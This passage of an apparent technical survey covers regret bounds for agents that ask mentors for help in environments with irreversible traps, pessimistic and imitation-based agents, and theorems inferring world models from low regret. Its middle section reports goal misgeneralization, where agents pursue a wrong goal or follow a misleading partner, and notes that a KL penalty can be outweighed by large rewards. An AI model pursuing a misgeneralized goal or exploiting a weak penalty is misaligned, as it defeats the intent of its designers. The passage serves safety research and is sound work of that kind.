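In HeavenHell, the agent needs to delegate only once to have zero regret in both worlds. Suppose it draws the hypothesis that left is the good direction. The advisor would never go left if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The advisor's move takes the agent to the good side and reveals which world it is in.

The proof shows that the agent can enter a trap only after discarding the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. The proof also limits the number of delegations. When the agent delegates because its hypotheses disagree, the hypotheses under which the advisor could take the action have a combined probability of at least η, and so do those that rule it out. The advisor's choice therefore gives the agent information of at least order ηε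 on average. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, it can expect to delegate at most about ln N/(ηε) times. Lowering η makes the agent less likely to enter a trap but increases the number of delegations.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's horizon. With suitable settings, Kosoy proves that under every one of the N hypotheses

Reg < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) / H]^(1/4).

Regret lies between 0 and 1, A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a mistake can be when it isn't fatal, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound tends to zero as H grows, so the class is learnable even though it may contain traps. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than H^(1/4), so making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the limit on delegations by a factor of about ten.

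The bound is weak for realistic horizons. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 1 and C = 1, it is vacuous until the horizon exceeds 64 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, that threshold rises to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ steps. The agent must also know the horizon in advance to set its parameters.

### Pessimism and precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a far larger class of worlds. Their agent has a prior over any countable set of world-models, such as all computable probabilistic environments, and another over a countable set of policies that the mentor might follow. They assume that the first set contains the true environment, that the second contains the mentor's actual policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive number. They assume nothing else about the mentor.

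The pessimistic agent selects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β. It then values each plan by its worst result in any of these models. Suppose four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 in the first two, 0.1 in the third and 0 in the fourth. An ordinary Bayesian agent chooses the new plan, which has an expected value of 0.82. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first three models, values the new plan at 0.1 and chooses the familiar one. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first two and chooses the new plan.

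An agent this cautious would explore too little on its own, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that world-model. It defers if the result exceeds the worst-case value of its best plan by more than a random positive amount. For example, if that amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the values are 0.9 for the mentor and 0.6 for the agent, it defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

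Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes to at least match the mentor's:

lim inf [Vₜ(agent, μ) − Vₜ(mentor, μ)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

The probability of deferring tends to zero because a model either loses its weight or ends up making predictions about the results of the agent's actions that match the true world. If the mentor kept looking better by a fixed margin, the agent would keep deferring and find out what the mentor's policy really earns.

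This theorem gives no rate, and it compares the two policies from wherever the agent is. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that guarantees of this kind, like asymptotic optimality, do not penalize earlier mistakes.

Cohen and Hutter prove a separate theorem about irreversible harm. Given a complexity class of events, designers can choose the set of world-models so that, for any event E in the class, a high enough β ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that the agent never causes E for the first time, and that E happens only if the mentor causes it first. The designers don't need to know how to define E, although the necessary β depends on it.

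For example, suppose E is the opening of a valve in a chemical plant. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the valve opens, then predicts zero reward forever. The agent can't distinguish this model from the true one before the valve opens. If β is high enough to include this model, the worst-case value of opening the valve is close to zero, so the pessimistic agent leaves it closed. The dogmatic prior kept AIXI on a bad policy in the same way, but here the mentor can open the valve and show that the model's prediction is wrong.

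The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, an agent that is pessimistic enough about this event leaves the first cure to its mentor. Another drawback is that, in general, nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs in a reasonable time. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the safety properties, but they don't prove this.

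### Why a mentor alone is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian inference for this reason. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y on input x doesn't cause a catastrophe in round t. The agent never sees these payoffs. Its probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own.

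Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero as T grows, because sublinear regret would still allow occasional disasters. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call the necessary assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

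|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Suppose the inputs are X-rays, L = 1 and two images are 0.01 apart. If the agent applies the mentor's answer for one image to the other, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe changes by at most 0.01.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case expected regret tends to 1 for any agent whose number of questions is sublinear in T. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor certainly does. This remains true when the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

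The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and chooses the safe action in each section independently. A wrong action carries no risk of catastrophe at the edge of a section and the most risk in the middle. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and in those it is wrong half the time. It makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025 each, which together reduce its chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. The proof depends on choosing the right number of sections. With a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%.

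### When asking works

The negative result needs mentors whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor follows a policy from a class Π that the agent knows, and that one of two conditions holds:

- Π has finite VC dimension d and the inputs are smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the policies in Π can produce every combination of two actions. Smooth means that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.
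- Π has finite Littlestone dimension d. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs one by one can force on the best learner.

For example, policies that act whenever a number exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1, because no such policy acts on the lower of two numbers but not the higher. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the opponent can keep choosing inputs from the range where the threshold might still be.

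Under either condition, with two actions and local generalization, the algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · [(d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ],

where D is the largest distance between two inputs. A standard method extends the result to more actions. Roughly speaking, if an agent could learn the mentor's policy in a world without catastrophes, it can also learn it in a world with them by asking for help.

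The algorithm has two parts. The first gives each policy in Π a weight that falls when the policy disagrees with the mentor, and asks the mentor questions at random times to update the weights. This limits the number of mistakes. The second compares each new input with earlier ones for which the mentor chose the action that the agent is about to take, and asks the mentor if none is close enough. By local generalization, this limits the regret from any one mistake. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L = 1, the agent asks about 100,000 questions and makes on the order of 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the regret, for a total of about 0.01.

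Survival is the only goal in this model. The 2024 paper left open whether a similar agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that one can. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward. If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

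The theorem keeps the conditions on Π and allows infinitely many states. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state. In the VC case, the next state must also be somewhat unpredictable, because the smoothness condition applies to it too. Under these conditions, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), times factors that include L, d, 1/σ, Dⁿ and a logarithm.

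The proof relies on the fact that the agent never sees payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the catastrophe bound from the first model holds for all admissible payoff functions at once. One can therefore choose payoffs afterwards that measure how far the agent's next state departs from what the mentor's action would have led to. If the total regret is small for every such choice, the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor would. The regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times the first model's bound on total lost payoff. That bound tends to zero, so the regret is sublinear.

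The three guarantees for agents that also seek reward differ in several ways.

| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | N finite MDPs | Any countable class | MDPs with infinitely many states and local generalization |
| Mentor | Avoids all traps, sometimes acts optimally | Any policy in a countable class | Any policy in a known, learnable class |
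| Benchmark | Optimal policy | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Mentor, from the start |
| Total regret | H^(3/4) | No rate | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Requests for help | H^(1/4) | Become rare, no rate | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Only Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to approach optimal reward when the mentor is suboptimal. The bound in her theorem contains the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states.

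Plaut and colleagues' own exponent approaches 1 as n grows. If we ignore the other factors, the share of steps with a question falls to 10% after 10,000 steps when one number describes each state, after 100 million steps for three numbers, and after 10²² steps for ten. They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

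### Imitating the mentor

Developers of language models use mentors in a different way. They train a network to imitate human text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for moving away from the imitation. The usual penalty is the KL divergence. For a policy that gives action a probability p(a), and an imitator that gives it q(a), this is

KL = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)).

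A policy that takes an action with certainty incurs a penalty of ln(1/q), where q is the probability that an imitator of the mentor gives to that action. If q were the mentor's own probability, the penalty would be infinite for any action the mentor would never take. But an imitator that hasn't seen enough of the mentor might give such an action a probability of 1/1000. The penalty is then only 6.9, and a large enough reward outweighs it.

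*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this weakness for an ideal Bayesian imitator. The penalty effectively forbids an action only if the imitator assigns almost no probability to the mentor taking it, and in a new situation few actions may meet that condition. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that implements the rule "Don't do anything I might never do".

The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and an equally plausible model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A Bayesian imitator averages the two models and gives the third action 0.05, so the penalty for taking it is 3.0. The pessimistic imitator gives the actions 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the penalty for taking the third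 is infinite. The remaining 0.2 is its probability of asking for help.

A parameter α determines which models count as plausible, and a smaller α includes more of them. If α is small enough, the mentor's true policy is among the plausible models, so q(a) is never higher than the mentor's own probability of taking action a. The penalty is then at least as strong as it would be with the real mentor in place of the imitator. The trained policy must be able to refuse to choose an action, and it may need human oversight indefinitely, which the paper describes as a possible drawback.

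The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves that the KL divergence between the cautious imitator and its mentor over t steps grows no faster than order t^(2/3). The average per step therefore tends to zero, but the constants are large. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the mentor's true policy and α = 0.001, the bound is about 8,100 · t^(2/3) and holds with 99% probability. If the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step, the divergence can't exceed about 0.69 per step, so the bound is vacuous for the first 1.6 trillion steps.

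### Tests on trained networks

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents on simulated control tasks with states from which they could not recover alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The agents learned to recognize and avoid such states, and to ask for help if they entered one. They needed less experience and fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. These agents can learn from such mistakes because a person can put the object back on the table, whereas the theorems are about cases where nobody can undo the first mistake.

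The network faces a harder test when it doesn't detect that anything is wrong. In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent can earn full reward by learning to run to the right. Nothing in its training distinguishes this goal from the intended one.

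In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used this setting, called CoinRun, to test whether asking a supervisor for help reduces the problem. They trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared several methods for deciding when to ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered a request only after the agent had already made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

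This is a problem for the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues (Plaut is also an author of the CoinRun study). Suppose the agent measures familiarity by comparing its internal states. Two screens that differ only in the position of the coin then have a distance of zero, although the mentor would act differently on them. No value of L satisfies local generalization, because the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and the left-hand side is not. Plaut and colleagues admit that their theorem in effect requires perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is an open problem. They argue that a suitable encoding of situations is enough, and that the agent needs only the distances that encoding implies. But the agent still needs a source for those distances, and training a network on reward does not favor keeping information that never affected the reward.

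The Bayesian agents instead use disagreement among their hypotheses as a warning signal, which works only if one of the hypotheses is true. An ordinary trained network has no explicit list of rival hypotheses, and a list of models that all ignored the coin wouldn't disagree about it.

Mentors can fail too. Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who never enters a trap, which few people could guarantee. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues allow a less reliable mentor, but the guarantee is then weaker. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all in settings where no mentor can act safely almost all the time.

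A network can also learn the wrong lesson from a good mentor. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers introduced a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order, the agent followed that one too, even though the agent's inputs included the reward it had just received.

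Still, people can assess the mentor's reliability before they deploy an agent. In the CoinRun experiment, the supervisor's help was useful, but the network couldn't reliably tell when it needed help. An agent that asks at random, as in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, doesn't need this ability. If it asks at 1% of steps, it will soon ask when the mentor would turn back for the coin. The answer can correct a mistake the agent keeps repeating, but the agent has a 99% chance of not asking before any particular step, including one it can't undo.

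## Theorems that infer a world model from low regret

The CoinRun agent in the previous section had learned to run right instead of tracking the coin, which fails when the coin is elsewhere. Since 2024, several papers have formalized this kind of observation, proving that an agent that keeps doing well across enough changes of environment or goal must contain information about how its world works.

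### Assuming a regret bound

The earlier sections covered proofs that a given algorithm, such as UCB, has small regret in a class of environments. The newer theorems assume that an agent has small regret and deduce what it must contain. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* places this work in a programme called selection theorems, which aims to prove that any agent selected for a certain kind of performance has some property, such as a world model.

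This reversal could let the theorems apply to trained networks. The proofs use only the agent's performance, so they hold whether gradient descent, evolution or a programmer produced it. Assuming optimality would exclude practically every network, but assuming low regret allows mistakes up to some limit δ. The theorems don't show that any particular network stays within that limit, which requires a separate proof about training or testing of the network.

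Regret also has a slightly different meaning here. It is the shortfall of a finished policy on a single task, so mistakes during training don't count.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 proves that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, but this function could prescribe the same action in every state. The theorem is often cited as proof that a good controller must have a model of the system it controls, but Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that it proves much less.

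### Low regret under interventions

Richens and Everitt describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside. The agent knows which intervention occurred but cannot retrain in the changed environment. It sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility U.

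Suppose an agent reads a barometer and predicts whether a storm is coming. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the agent should ignore the reading, because barometers don't cause storms. If barometers did cause storms, the agent should predict one. Past records of readings and storms can fit either direction of causation, but the correct response to the intervention depends on the direction. We can therefore infer the direction from the behavior of an agent that responds correctly.

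The agent's choices can also reveal probabilities. Suppose there is no barometer, a storm comes on 20% of days, and the agent scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A machine causes a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The probability of a storm is then q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 1/2 at q = 0.375. As q rises, an optimal agent switches to predicting storms at this point. An observer who sees the switch can work out the natural rate of storms as (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2. If the agent's regret can be up to 0.02, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.3625 and q = 0.3875, and the observer's estimate lies between 0.184 and 0.216. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error.

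The general theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable, such as fixing its value or adding 5 to it. It also includes random mixtures of these. Suppose that for every such intervention σ, the agent's policy π_σ satisfies

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ.

Then for almost all environments, these policies determine an approximate causal model P′ of the variables that affect the utility, with

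|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ err(δ).

Here err(0) = 0, and err(δ) grows linearly when δ is small. The model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model with a small error ε is enough to find policies whose regret is linear in ε.

The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average. The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment and that the decision not affect it. The last condition fits a classifier better than a robot. Richens and Everitt expected that this condition could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

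The required range of interventions is much harder to meet, because the agent must cope with local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment, and who must assess their risks without experimenting on them. A network trained on hospital records might encounter a few such changes, usually unlabelled. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still encode some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

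### Low regret on long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps.

The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. These can form sequences, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might be told either to repair a machine in several steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy π that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth at most n,

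P(π achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest probability with which any policy achieves it).

If the best policy would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem states that the policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n. For p = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the bound is 0.075 if δ = 0.1 and 0.22 if δ = 0.9. At depth 10,001, both bounds are ten times smaller. So even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode accurate information if it does so on every goal of that depth.

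Inferring a world model from low regret requires long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour on goals for the next step gives no information about the size of any transition probability. An agent choosing between two actions that reach the target with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 makes the same choice as one facing 0.2 and 0.1, because it only needs to know which action is better.

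### Recovering a transition probability

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number can estimate it from the robot's policy:

1. Choose a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm and then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times. After each push it returns to the closed door.
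3. See which arm the robot raises.
4. Repeat this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the robot first raises its left arm. Call this threshold k*.
5. Estimate the probability as (k* − 1/2)/10.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal robot therefore switches at k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25.

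The regret bound limits how far the switch can move. At k = 2, the worse alternative is 62% as likely to succeed as the better one, so a robot with δ = 0.1 can't choose it. A robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at k = 2, 3 or 4. If the door has to be pushed 1,000 times, even the robot with δ = 0.5 must switch between k = 294 and k = 306, so the estimate is within 0.007 of the true value. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so ten attempts require a depth of 21 and 1,000 attempts a depth of 2,001.

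To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that means 2,000 combinations and, at 100 attempts each, up to about 200,000 questions, or about 14,000 if the observer finds each switch by repeatedly halving the range of k. A world of twenty objects with ten states each, like the one in the section on Kosoy's agenda, has more than 10⁴⁰ combinations.

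### An experiment that breaks the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. At every amount of training, the agents had the worst possible regret, 1, on some goals. The theorem gives no information when δ = 1, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a modest average error.

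| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues report that the average error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret is at most 0.04. The trend therefore comes from comparing better-trained agents with worse-trained ones. Each row of the table shows that, for agents with the same amount of training, deeper questions soon stop reducing the error.

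This is probably because each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, although the recovery algorithm saw only the resulting choices. With deeper questions, the algorithm therefore recovers the agent's own model more exactly, including its mistakes. With twenty times as much experience, the error at depth 600 falls by a factor of five, close to the √20 (about 4.5) expected if each agent had simply counted transitions. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work outside the theorem's assumptions, but not that a network built without an explicit model contains a world model.

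### Why one limit cannot hold at every depth

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the assumption of uniformly low regret is unrealistic. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy isn't optimal, then for every δ below 1 there is some goal on which its success probability is less than 1 − δ times the best possible. (The theorem of Richens and colleagues also covers policies with memory.)

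The objection matters because Richens and colleagues write that, for any δ below 1, one can recover an arbitrarily accurate model if the depth n is large enough. This requires δ to stay fixed as n grows. Suppose instead that each additional sub-goal lowers an agent's success by 1% relative to the best policy, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. For p = 0.5, the error bound reaches its minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100. It rises to 0.39 at depth 500 and is vacuous at depth 1,000.

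Richens and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They note that their proof needs low regret only on a small set of goals, and their experiment relaxes the assumption to an average. Lu and colleagues go further and certify each transition separately. An agent that shops online may depend on knowing what happens when it logs in, while its mistakes about other pages make no difference. If the agent's δ is below 0.5 on the goals that test one particular transition, then

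|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For n = 100, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.3, this gives 0.017, while the earlier formula gives 0.067. However, the second term doesn't shrink as n grows. The certification algorithm also takes the true value of p as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can confirm that an agent understands a transition the testers already understand, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

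### Average regret

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case regret bound with a bound on average regret and allows randomized policies. Testers can estimate average regret from a random sample of goals, whereas a worst-case bound could fail on a goal they never tried.

The method uses the same kind of bet as the door example. Suppose the two alternatives would succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret, as a fraction of the best choice's success probability, is 0.75w. A regret of 0.03 then means that it chooses wrongly 4% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, even an agent that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. So a small regret limits how often the agent chooses wrongly only when one alternative is much more likely to succeed than the other.

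Let N be the number of attempts and δ̄ the average regret over all states, actions, next states and thresholds, each with equal weight. Choose any cut-off m between 0 and 1/2, and count a bet as clear if its probabilities differ from 1/2 by at least m. Nayebi proves that

average |p̂ − p| ≤ t/√N + δ̄/c + (a term of order 1/N),

where t = √((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)) and c = 4m/(1 + 2m). With m = 0.25, 10,000 attempts and δ̄ = 0.01, the first two terms add up to 0.032.

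This number is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because ignorance also gives a low average when there are many states. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05, and an observer who sets every estimate to zero has an average error of 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k" needs no knowledge of the world, and its average regret is at most about 0.05. With a million states, this error and this regret bound both fall to about one in a million, so an average regret of 0.01 would be no evidence of knowledge. An average can also hide complete ignorance of one transition, which adds at most 0.0005 to the average regret in the 20-state world with 5 actions.

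Nayebi also addresses agents that see only part of their world, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions. An agent with low average regret again seldom bets wrong when one outcome is clearly more likely. But the bets show only whether a probability is above or below 1/2, and Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities and the same best bets.

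Testers can estimate a probability by letting the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For K = 10 and δ̄ = 0.005, the bound is 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

Another theorem concerns an agent whose memory is the same after two different histories. It bets the same way after both, so if the histories call for opposite bets, at least one of its bets must be bad. Let r be the probability that, for a random pair of histories and a random test, the agent's memory is the same after both histories but each history clearly favours a different bet. The agent's average regret over random pairs and tests is then at least rc/2.

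### Agents that aren't told which world they are in

The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem know which intervention has taken place. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their agent has to work out from its own experience which of several worlds it is in, and it acts only on what it has stored in memory.

Suppose two worlds share a state where the good actions in one world are bad in the other. The difference in value is at least g, and every near-optimal policy reaches this state at a given time, t₁ in one world and t₂ in the other, with probability at least ρ. Let ε be the agent's largest regret over all worlds and goals, γ the discount factor and T an upper limit on both times. Yamin and colleagues prove that if ε < ½ργᵀg, the agent's memory at the shared state must have a different distribution in each world. The total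 variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, is at least

1 − ε/(ργ^(t₁)g) − ε/(ργ^(t₂)g).

With ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, t₁ = t₂ = 10, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the distance is at least 0.78.

This theorem shows that memory must distinguish the worlds, but not that it contains their transition probabilities. To show that, Yamin and colleagues also assume that memory is enough to predict the value of every action, within ε_val, for a set of goals that test the next step. A decoder can then recover the next-state probabilities from memory with error at most 2(ε_val + ε_span), where ε_span measures how closely the test goals match the features of the next state that the decoder should get right.

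They tested these ideas on trained networks in ForkWorld, a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in one of the two worlds the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. A network without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, worse than the 50% it could get by guessing, because contradictory training signals kept it from settling on a direction. Networks with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes. A network without memory that received the label succeeded every time.

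Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the world from each network's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, it did no better than chance. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm, its accuracy was 97% to 100% for networks with memory and 50% for the memoryless one. A decoder that predicted the next state from one recurrent network's memory was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. Using the memoryless network's internal state gave no improvement over that guess.

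These results support the idea behind the theorem, but the agents don't satisfy its premise, because regret is measured against a policy that already knows which world it is in. No agent can know that on its first visit to the fork. As in HeavenHell, any choice is wrong in one of the two worlds, though here the agent can turn back.

### Containing a model and using it

Recovering a model from behaviour doesn't show that an agent plans with it. The door procedure would recover accurate probabilities even from a table that lists the right action for every history and goal, though the table never simulates anything. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is closer than "need" to what the theorem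 establishes.

A network that handles far more goals than it could memorize must compute its answers somehow. A world model would be a natural way to do this, but the theorems don't rule out other ways. Experiments that change a network's internal state give better evidence of a world model. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predictions changed to fit the altered board.

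Examining a network's internal state can also reveal knowledge that the agent fails to act on. One of the recurrent networks in ForkWorld reached its goal in only 75% of episodes, though its internal state identified the world almost perfectly after the first visit to the fork. Recovering a world model from behaviour, however, does not require access to the network's weights.

The goals in the proofs are unlike most tasks that networks are trained for. A language model could be given the door problem in words, but it wouldn't necessarily have low regret on a thousand repetitions. Its regret would have to be measured, and a later section covers such measurements for much simpler tasks.

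Measuring regret directly requires knowing how well the best policy would do. For the door, this depends on the probability the observer wants to recover. In their experiment, Richens and colleagues could calculate regret because they had generated the environment themselves. They hope the method will help people supervise agents that understand a domain better than their supervisors do, but those supervisors couldn't calculate the agent's regret in the same way.

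Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem without this requirement. If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, we can recover that model by asking the same questions, whether or not the model is accurate. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model.

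## Regret bounds for very wide neural networks

The theorems about world models assume that an agent has low regret but don't explain how a network would achieve it. For one simple kind of problem, researchers have proved regret bounds for neural networks trained by gradient descent. The proofs apply only to networks so wide that training barely changes any single weight, and such a network behaves like a much simpler method.

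### Contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the agent gets some information about each arm before choosing. For example, a news website might describe each of four articles and the current reader with 20 numbers, show one article and see whether the reader clicks on it. In each of T rounds, the agent sees K such descriptions, called contexts, and picks an arm. Its reward is

h(x) + noise,

where x is the context of the chosen arm and h is an unknown function with values between 0 and 1. The benchmark for regret is an agent that always picks the arm with the highest h(x). The agent's choices don't affect later contexts, so there are no traps.

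The same context may never appear twice, so the agent has to generalize. If h is a weighted sum of n input numbers, a version of UCB has regret of order n√T, up to logarithmic factors. Applying this result to a network, with n as the number of weights, gives a useless bound. A tiny network with 420 weights would have a bound of 42,000 after 10,000 rounds, but regret cannot exceed 10,000.

### The neural tangent kernel

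Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ, and θ₀ for its random initial weights. The gradient g(x) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of fixed features, so theorists can analyse it with the tools for linear bandits.

The approximation is good for wide networks because many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the output changes by 0.001 per unit change in each. Moving every weight by 0.001 in the right direction raises the output by 1. With a trillion weights and a sensitivity of one millionth, moving each weight by one millionth has the same effect.

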